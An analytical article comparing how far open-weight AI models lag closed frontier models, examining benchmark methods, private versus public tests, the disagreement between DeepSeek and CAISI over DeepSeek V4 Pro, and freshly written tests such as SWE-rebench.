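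So no open-weight model had reached the frontier on the index that Dborin extrapolated. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index is better for measuring the lag in months, because the firm designed it for comparisons over time. Raschka's figure on that index is 93 days, or about three months, which is shorter than Dborin's flat average but clearly not zero.

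## Do open-weight models do worse on private tests?

Epoch AI thought its estimate of a four-month lag might be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The questions in these tests are unpublished, so developers can't easily train on them.

In May 2026, WeirdML's developers, who maintain a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, compared open-weight and closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. They estimated that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

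### A clock for every score

The method measures lag at a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model doing so. For example, o1-preview was the first model to reach several thresholds, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of those about 4.3 months later. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those lags counts.

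The invented example with five models gives these clocks:

| Threshold | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 January (Closed-1) | 1 July (Open-1) | 6 months |
| 55 | 1 April (Closed-2) | 1 July (Open-1) | 3 months |
| 60 | 1 April (Closed-2) | 1 December (Open-2) | 8 months |
| 65 | 1 September (Closed-3) | 1 December (Open-2) | 3 months |
| 70 | 1 September (Closed-3) | Still running | Not counted |

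The four finished gaps average five months, although both open-weight models were only three months behind when they were released. Open-1 had just missed the threshold of 60, so that gap kept growing until Open-2 was released. The same thing happens in the real data. Kimi K2.5 reached one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, about 10 months after the closed frontier did, although the model itself was less than 10 months behind.

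The 8-to-10-month figure is therefore the typical age of a gap when a new open-weight model closes it. It is more comparable to Epoch AI's average lag than to a release-day lag like Raschka's 64 days.

The WeirdML team collected about 110 gaps that open-weight models have closed, dated each by the release of the model that closed it, and drew separate smoothed curves for private and public tests. Both curves are lowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and have risen since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes little difference from July 2024 onward, but the Chinese lag is notably longer before then.

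An earlier post about WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, helps explain the shape of the curves. On that test, DeepSeek-R1 never fully caught up with the closed reasoning models, and 11 months after o1-preview no other open-weight model had either. DeepSeek-R1 matched some closed-model scores soon after they were set, which produced short gaps. The scores it missed count as long gaps, recorded at the later date when an open-weight model matched them. So part of the rise after January 2025 comes from closed models' progress in late 2024.

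The 110 gaps are also not independent. One strong release can close gaps on many benchmarks at once, so the latest part of each curve may depend on only a few models.

### Weak points in the 17-benchmark comparison

The method works only if the testers have run all the important models. A missing strong open-weight model makes the gap look too long because open-weight models seem to reach the threshold later than they did, and a missing strong closed model makes it look too short because closed models seem to reach it later. The researchers rejected thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly.

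Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The researchers overruled some, always to include a gap that Claude had rejected. That doesn't clearly favour either side, but it makes the result depend on guesses about how untested models would have scored. The data, code and reasons for each decision are public, so others can check how much the guesses matter.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how one missing result could affect the estimate. The model, released in April 2026, had no official score on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI, a US government institute that tests AI models, had run it on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but under different conditions from the official results, so its score was hard to use. One of the researchers had expected the model to shorten the measured gap more than it did, and said further scores could change the results.

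Luck is another source of bias. Suppose a closed model's true ability is just below a threshold, but random variation gives it a 25% chance of reaching the threshold. If the tester runs four such models, the chance that at least one reaches it is 68%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so the recorded date when closed models first reach a threshold tends to be too early, which lengthens the measured gap. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't correct for it.

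The difference between public and private benchmarks may depend more on who ran the tests. An independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on six of the 17 benchmarks. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Four of the public benchmarks rely heavily on scores reported by developers or other outsiders. Developers reported about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

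Many of the self-reported scores are from 2023 and 2024, so they affect estimates of the past gap more than the current one. But on the more recent Humanity's Last Exam, the self-reported scores are mainly for open-weight models. If developers report flattering scores for these models, the gap on public tests will look too short, even if none of the models has seen the questions. Private results avoid this problem because developers can't run the tests. Comparing only the six independently run benchmarks would be fairer.

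The private benchmarks also have flaws that could make the measured gap too long. Four of the eight are only partly private, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material and the ARC-AGI questions pass through closed developers' APIs. This could give closed models an advantage. Testers also often run open-weight models through hosting companies to keep private questions away from the models' developers, and faults at those companies could lower the models' scores.

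The private and public benchmarks also test different skills. Of the skills tested, reasoning had the largest gap, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open-weight models might therefore do worse on private benchmarks because the questions are private or because the models are weaker at reasoning, and these data can't show which.

Nearly all these problems would exaggerate the difference between public and private tests. Open-weight models probably do lag further on private tests, but the increase in the lag, from 4–6 months to 8–10, is too large to attribute to contamination and benchmark-targeting alone.

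Developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain, so even private scores may be somewhat inflated. The researchers suspect that the gap on real work is larger than private tests show, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, though they call this speculation.

### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis has also been moving its Intelligence Index towards private tests. When it released version 4.2 in September 2026, it said that more private test sets would help "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It says version 4.3 raised private tests' share of the index's weight from 40% to 45%.

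*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that tests with private question sets or hidden answers make up 60% of the index's weight in version 5. The update to version 5 widened Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from 3 points to 12.

The table gives scores on version 5 from IT之家 and Google DeepMind.

| Model | Weights on 27 October | Score |
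| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (added 28 October) | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 49 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Released | 32 |

By the time Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and Kimi was 13 points behind.

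Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it also scored 9 points above Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the same company. Fable 5.1 was only 3 points ahead of Kimi. Raschka counts Kimi's release-day lag of 64 days from Fable 5.1, which is just above Kimi on this index too, so the wider score gap is not evidence of a much longer time lag.

Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions of the index reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* instead uses the Progress Index to chart open-weight and closed models over time.

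### Contamination, targeting or different tests?

IT之家 thinks the gap widened because the new private questions and the greater weight on practical agentic tasks removed inflation from scores tuned to public benchmarks. But the private share rose only from 45% to 60%, and a simple calculation shows that this increase can't explain all of the widening.

Suppose the tests themselves had stayed the same and only their weights had changed. Let P be the open-weight model's gap to the leader on private tests, and Q its gap on public ones. Then:

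0.45P + 0.55Q = 3

0.60P + 0.40Q = 12

The solution is P = 36 and Q = −24, so the open-weight model would have to trail by 36 points on private tests and lead by 24 on public ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also falls well behind closed models on some public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks four of the nine tests as not private: HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so it accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15%, Kimi was 29 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

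Open-weight models did comparatively well on one of the other five tests, FrontierCode 2.0. It contains 132 tasks from open-source software projects and measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, compared with 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, even though Argon is 18 points ahead of DeepSeek on the whole index.

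The tests also changed between versions 4.3 and 5. Artificial Analysis' *AIトレンド* lists GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) among the tests in version 4.3. Version 5 dropped all three, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, and kept only the hard part of CritPt, a physics test. A model could lose ground just because it was better at the tests that Artificial Analysis removed.

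The new tests also spread scores further apart. According to IT之家, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering, grew from 20 points to 29. GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Each model has the same training at every setting, so contamination probably doesn't explain the wider spread. If the gap between open-weight and closed models had grown in the same proportion, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. That would explain up to 3 of the 9 extra points, although the comparison is rough because effort may matter more on some tests than on others.

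An earlier update had a similar effect. The first column of scores below is from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April. The second is from Artificial Analysis (2026), which introduced version 4.1, with harder and more agentic tests, in June.

| Model | April | June | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |
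| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |

Changing the tests doubled Kimi K2.6's gap to GPT-5.5 from 6 points to 12, without any new release. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less ground and moved from behind the other two open-weight models to ahead of them. The effect evidently varies a good deal between open-weight models, so a single correction for "public benchmark inflation" would be wrong for many of them.

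Open-weight models don't always trail by much on harder tests, either. In July, Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Open-weight models may be more closely tuned to familiar benchmarks, or they may be weaker at long or specialised tasks. These results fit both explanations equally well. Contamination, in the narrow sense of test questions appearing in the training data, has the least support because some of the largest gaps are on public tests.

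### How to tell the explanations apart

Keeping questions private protects against contamination much better than against benchmark-targeting. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, a test of office work across several business applications. AutomationBench's software is public, so a developer could build similar practice tasks and improve a model's score on the private ones without seeing them.

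A better comparison would take an open-weight model and a closed one with the same score on a public benchmark, then run both models on new tests with the same harness and effort. If the open-weight model's score drops further, the type of test indicates why.

| New test | Contamination | Benchmark-targeting | Weakness on harder or different tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private questions from the same source as the public ones | Larger drop | No difference | No difference |
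| Private test of the same skill and difficulty, in an unfamiliar format | Larger drop | Larger drop | No difference |
| Harder private test of other skills | Larger drop | Larger drop | Larger drop |

For example, suppose a closed model and an open-weight model both score 70% on the public questions. On private questions from the same source, the closed model scores 68% and the open-weight one 60%. The 8-point gap suggests contamination. On a test in an unfamiliar format, they score 65% and 52%. The gap widens to 13 points, and the extra 5 points suggest benchmark-targeting.

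Version 5 of the Intelligence Index is closest to the last row of the table, where all three explanations predict the same result, so its scores do little to show which explanation is right. The 17-benchmark study has a similar problem because its private and public tests differ in subject, difficulty and who ran them.

Revelo's *Code Index* comes closer to the first row. It combines private tasks based on SWE-Lancer and two versions of Terminal-Bench, all established coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 leads with 48.3, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 38.9, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.4. Kimi K3, also open-weight, scores 36.1, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 35.6. These open-weight models haven't collapsed on unseen questions. However, Revelo ran the models in different harnesses, including Claude Code for the Claude models and a minimal one for DeepSeek. Measuring contamination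 would also require each model's score on the public versions of the same tasks, in the same harness.

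## Why did DeepSeek and a US government institute disagree by six months?

In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek measured its own open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also measured it, and the two reached very different results.

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April, the month of its release, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, a closed model that was then eight months old. CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's published scores that the company was presenting V4 Pro as level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month disagreement is the difference between those two ages.

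### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was longer than two months. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company writes that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this it concludes that V4 Pro trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of long tasks with tools, V4 Pro scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old.

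The two-month figure fits the report's main table better than it fits the report's text. The table compares V4 Pro with three closed models on 22 tests. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests where both have scores. It beats GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17 and ties on one. Many of the margins are small, so "about as capable" is only a slightly generous summary of the table.

Other readers accepted DeepSeek's own estimate. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the report as an admission that V4 Pro matches models about half a year old, which is close to the common estimate of a seven-month American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) also quotes the three-to-six-month range, but adds that the gap "feels further". If DeepSeek's written estimate is the right one to compare with CAISI's eight months, the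 disagreement shrinks to between two and five months.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. It describes two of them as held-out and uncontaminated:

- PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, using the original code as a reference.
- The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains visual puzzles that only a limited number of outside organisations may have seen.

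The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University. In each, the solver has to exploit a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The remaining tests cover science, software repairs and competition mathematics.

The table shows the scores as percentages. The weights follow from CAISI's rule that all domains count equally and all benchmarks within a domain count equally.

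| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 | No score |
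| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| **Fitted rating** | | | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **749** |

CAISI got the ratings from item response theory, the method behind the ECI. Unlike the ECI, CAISI's one-parameter version uses results on individual questions and has no slope parameter, so it assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

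CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 3^(D/200), which means that a 200-point lead triples the odds. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds are almost exactly three times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5 and gives it a 93% chance on the same task.

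V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap closed model, by only 51 points. The 95% intervals on their ratings are ±28 points for V4 Pro and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the two models might well be equally capable.

To estimate the lag over time, CAISI fitted ratings to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models. The American line led by about eight months, which agrees with the direct comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.

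### Three tests produce most of the gap

V4 Pro is close to the leading models in mathematics and science. It beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It is far behind the leading models on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, which together make up half the total weight.

When models have answered the same questions, a one-parameter statistical model ranks them by their weighted number of correct answers, so the weighted average of the scores in the table is a reasonable guide to what drives the ratings. That average is 63% for V4 Pro, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for GPT-5.5. These three tests account for about 18 points of the 20-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and for the whole gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

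The next table shows how those gaps would change with other weights. It is only an illustration, since CAISI would have to refit its model to get new ratings.

| Tests included | V4 Pro's gap to Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five domains, CAISI's weights | 7.7 points | 20.0 points |
| All nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Without mathematics | 10.3 | 24.5 |
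| Without cyber | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| Without abstract reasoning | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Without cyber, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 0.6 | 4.8 |

In the last row, V4 Pro is level with a closed model released in February, which is close to the result from DeepSeek's own scores. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of tests.

However, the six tests behind that last row do not separate models well. GPT-5.4 mini averages 82% on them and Opus 4.6 averages 85%, although CAISI's full ratings put the two models 250 points apart. On the mathematics tests, every model scores at least 90%. V4 Pro's near parity with Opus 4.6 on these tests is therefore weak evidence that it is as capable, because GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker model, also scores close to Opus 4.6.

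Lambert (2026) objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, a few days before V4 Pro came out, that a single "distance" hides which abilities a model has. V4 Pro is a good example, because it would have almost no lag in competition mathematics but looks like GPT-5.4 mini in cyber skill.

### Did private questions cause the gap?

Contamination is a possible explanation, since two of the three tests use questions that DeepSeek couldn't easily have trained on. The two software tests seem at first to support this, because V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench.

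But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scores 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, a drop similar to V4 Pro's 30 points. Opus 4.6 drops 19 points and GPT-5.5 only 3. PortBench seems to separate stronger models from weaker ones, whether they are open-weight or closed. Contamination could explain V4 Pro's drop only if something similar had also inflated GPT-5.4 mini's score on SWE-bench Verified.

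The cyber test is also evidence against contamination as the main cause. It uses challenges from an existing platform and CAISI doesn't count it as held-out, yet V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 on it by 14 points, about as much as on the two held-out tests. V4 Pro is probably weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks than at the kinds of questions common in public benchmarks. DeepSeek could have caused that by targeting familiar benchmarks, but we can't tell from these scores whether it did.

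### The two tests that both sides ran

DeepSeek and CAISI both reported scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, so comparing those scores can separate the effect of the set-up from the effect of the choice of tests.

| Test | Model | DeepSeek's figure | CAISI's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | V4 Pro | 90.1% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |
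| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |

DeepSeek's and CAISI's results agree on GPQA Diamond, a set of questions with short answers. CAISI ran this test partly to check that it had installed V4 Pro correctly on its own hardware. The match makes a faulty installation unlikely, although it provides little evidence about tasks that require the model to use tools over many steps.

SWE-bench Verified is such a test, and V4 Pro scored almost 7 points lower on it when CAISI tested it, while Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points lower. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget. It ran the models in a standard harness with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task. DeepSeek used a harness it built itself, with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens.

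The set-up could therefore explain part of the disagreement. Suppose it lowered V4 Pro's scores by 5 points more than closed models' scores on each of the three tests of this kind (SWE-bench Verified, PortBench and the cyber test). Those tests carry 40% of the weight, so V4 Pro's weighted average would be 2 points too low. Near V4 Pro's level, 2 points correspond to about 50 rating points, at 25 per point. The closed frontier gained about 460 rating points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 55 a month, so correcting for the set-up would shorten the lag by about a month.

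V4 Pro's cyber score adds a similar uncertainty, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the score on the full set. If the true score were 42% instead of 32%, the lag would again be about a month shorter.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

The most detailed criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026) in the Interconnects newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They attribute the large difference in ratings to the same three tests. They point out that CAISI estimated the score on one test, keeps another private and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They prefer to compare the result with the ECI, on which they see a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

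Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the gap is an artefact. The three tests dominate the rating partly because models already score close to the maximum on the others. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is a minor problem, since CAISI used the average score across tasks for every model.

The objection to private tests is harder to answer. Outsiders can rerun most of the tests on which V4 Pro does well, but they can't rerun PortBench. CAISI has promised a full description of it but hasn't given a date. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 could check the result on its puzzles, but V4 Pro had no official score on them in May. Closed models may also have a slight advantage, since the private questions presumably passed through their developers' servers.

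In response to the charge that it picked convenient tests, CAISI says it committed to the suite beforehand. That rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but it doesn't show that the suite was a neutral sample of useful skills. CAISI had also changed the suite since it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model from November 2025. That evaluation used eight benchmarks in four domains and didn't include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI had good reason to update the suite, because all seven models in that evaluation scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. As a result, though, the eight-month figure depends heavily on tests that CAISI had only recently adopted.

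One of CAISI's charts is less balanced than its rating. The chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lags. The rating of 800 also includes the mathematics and science tests.

Brand, who wrote most of the Interconnects passage, objects more broadly that CAISI and the ECI understate what models can do by using simple harnesses, when developers train their models to work in richer ones such as Claude Code. He says benchmarks with simple set-ups suggest that models can't yet port applications between languages, even though the JavaScript tool Bun has moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change. However, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench with the simple harness. CAISI kept the harness and token budgets the same to make the comparison fair. Giving each model its preferred harness would probably raise most scores, but it is unclear whether the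 gap would shrink. Lambert, Brand's co-author, disagrees with him and thinks closed models lead by more.

### A government with an interest

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and CAISI's earlier work gives some reason for caution. When CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it described shortcomings in performance, cost and security and warned of risks to US national security. But its 2026 evaluation found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, an odd result for an agency to publish if it wanted only to discredit DeepSeek. A possible political motive is a good reason to want outside checks on PortBench, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

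The Decoder also contrasts a widening gap in CAISI's chart with a roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In its text, CAISI estimates the American lead at roughly eight months and doesn't claim it is growing. The chart and the text are compatible, because a constant lag in months produces a widening gap in points whenever the frontier speeds up.

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Brand and Lambert describe its result as a gap between open-weight models and the American frontier. Both descriptions fit the comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5, since V4 Pro is open-weight and GPT-5 is closed. Only the first fits the trend, because CAISI's Chinese line leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama. CAISI's eight months should therefore be compared with Epoch AI's seven-month gap between Chinese and American models, not its four-month gap between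 open-weight and closed ones.

The eight-month estimate may also be slightly too high if CAISI missed a better Chinese model. CAISI calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so one it hadn't evaluated could be better. Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored slightly higher than V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index in April.

On these data, eight months is a plausible lag for hard agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but probably too long for a broad average. Correcting for the set-up and the estimated cyber score could reduce the estimate to about six months, which is the top of DeepSeek's range and matches Epoch AI's stricter estimate. The two-month figure is much harder to defend because it relies on tests that barely separate Opus 4.6 from a small model.

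### Later models

CAISI has not produced an equally broad estimate for the strongest open-weight models released since. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's cyber skills. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, their aggregate estimate for the model had a wider margin of error because it used only one benchmark.

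DeepSeek replaced the model that CAISI tested with an upgraded V4 Pro in August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026). It then commissioned an outside evaluation of the new version from Concordia AI. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers safety, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about the lag. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek could not revise the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. An evaluation meant to settle the disagreement could use the same terms.

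DeepSeek's scores again differed from those of outside evaluators in September, when the company released V4.1 Flash with some benchmark results above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early third-party evidence supported the model's value for money more than a clear lead in ability. V4.1 Flash also trails both closed models on Revelo's private coding tasks.

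## What do newly written and regularly renewed tests show?

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended, even if the question has been public ever since. Using new questions can therefore protect a test as well as secrecy can, while letting anyone inspect the test and rerun it. Outsiders can't do that with a private test such as CAISI's PortBench.

The protection lasts only until the questions are online, because developers can then train their next models on them. Testers therefore have to keep finding new questions.

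### Where the new questions come from

Some testers keep a rolling set of dated tasks. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so users can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. *LiveBench* (2024) draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets, and marks answers automatically against known correct ones. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026). On that schedule, a model whose training ended three months ago could have seen about half of the current questions.

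SWE-rebench, run by a team at the cloud company Nebius, uses bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model gets the report and a working copy of the project, and has to write a fix that passes the tests the project's developers wrote for their own solution, without breaking anything that worked before. The team runs every model five times in the same simple harness.

MathArena, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on problems from newly held mathematics competitions. *MathArena* (2025) covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions held that year, and confirms that contamination affected older benchmarks.

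A third option is to write a fresh copy of an old test, which gives the most direct check for memorised answers.

### Which models dropped on new questions?

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models with the same prompt on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k, a matching set written for the paper. Yi-6B-Chat's score fell furthest, from 43.7% on GSM8k to 35.7% on GSM1k. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. Nine of the ten largest drops were in open-weight models, and the tenth was in Cohere's closed model Command.

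The leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4, showed little sign of a drop. But the open-weight models with the ten largest drops were fairly small, with at most 34 billion parameters, so the difference may have been due as much to size as to openness.

LiveCodeBench found a similar pattern in programming. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on contest problems published from September 2023 onwards, around the time of the models' release, than on earlier ones. Some fine-tuned open-weight models also did well on HumanEval, an older test of short programs, but poorly on LiveCodeBench, while closed models tended to do well on both. The two tests differ in style and difficulty, so the gap between them could come from benchmark-targeting as well as contamination.

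These findings show that some open-weight models had inflated scores in 2024. They say little about the much larger models that lead today.

### The lag on SWE-rebench

SWE-rebench (2026) reports full results for 57 tasks from February 2026. Its static public counterpart is SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have been online since 2023. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run of SWE-bench Verified by its maintainers, who also used one simple harness for every model.

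The comparison below counts back from 13 February 2026, when SWE-rebench added the open-weight model GLM-5. For each test, it pairs the best open-weight score with the oldest closed model in the results that scored at least as high. The January scores come from AI-Radar (2026) and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026).

| Test | Best open-weight model | Oldest closed model at that level | Closed model's release | Lag |
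| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (static) | MiniMax M2.5, 75.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% | 24 November 2025 | 81 days |
| SWE-rebench, January tasks | Kimi K2 Thinking, 43.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47.1% | 29 September 2025 | 137 days |
| SWE-rebench, February tasks | GLM-5, 62.8% | GPT-5.2, 64.4% | 11 December 2025 | 64 days |

The 64 days in the last row run from December 11 to February 13. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) collects developers' own scores on the benchmark of that name. These also give a lag of 81 days, since MiniMax M2.5's 80.2% is just below Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

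The fresh test gives a longer lag than the static one in one month and a shorter lag in the next. If contamination made the lag look much shorter than it is, both fresh editions should show a longer lag than the static test.

The February result depends on very few tasks. GLM-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.8 percentage points, or 1.6 of the 57 tasks. If Sonnet 4.5 had solved two more tasks on average, it would have been the oldest closed model at GLM-5's level, and the lag would have been 137 days, as in January.

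SWE-rebench gives GLM-5's score an error of ±0.86 points, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The error from having only n tasks is roughly:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.628 × 0.372 / 57) = 0.064, or 6.4 points

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) shows this effect in its results on 60 Python tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36% (95% interval 24% to 48%), and the open-weight GLM-4.7 scored 27% (17% to 38%). On 60 Go tasks, GLM-4.7 led by 17% to 15%. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of this error, because hard tasks tend to be hard for all of them, but a difference of one or two tasks is still very weak evidence that one model is better.

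The best evidence of an inflated static score comes from MiniMax M2.5, which beat GLM-5 by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 2.5 points on the January tasks and 8.2 on the February ones. MiniMax may have trained its model on the old tasks or on many similar ones. The model may also have been unlucky, since 2.5 points is about one of the 48 January tasks. GLM-5 did relatively well on both tests.

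### Harder months and easier months

Scores on a rolling test aren't comparable between editions, so a higher score on a later edition doesn't mean that the model improved. GLM-5 scored 42.1% on the January tasks and 62.8% on the February ones, a gain of almost 21 points, while Sonnet 4.5 gained 13.

Both the tasks and the set-up had changed by February. The team had removed its limit of 80 steps per task, dropped worked examples from the prompt and given models the names of functions that some tests required. Removing the limit could have made longer tasks easier for models that tended to run out of steps. Comparing open-weight scores from February with closed-model scores from January would make open-weight models appear to have overtaken the frontier.

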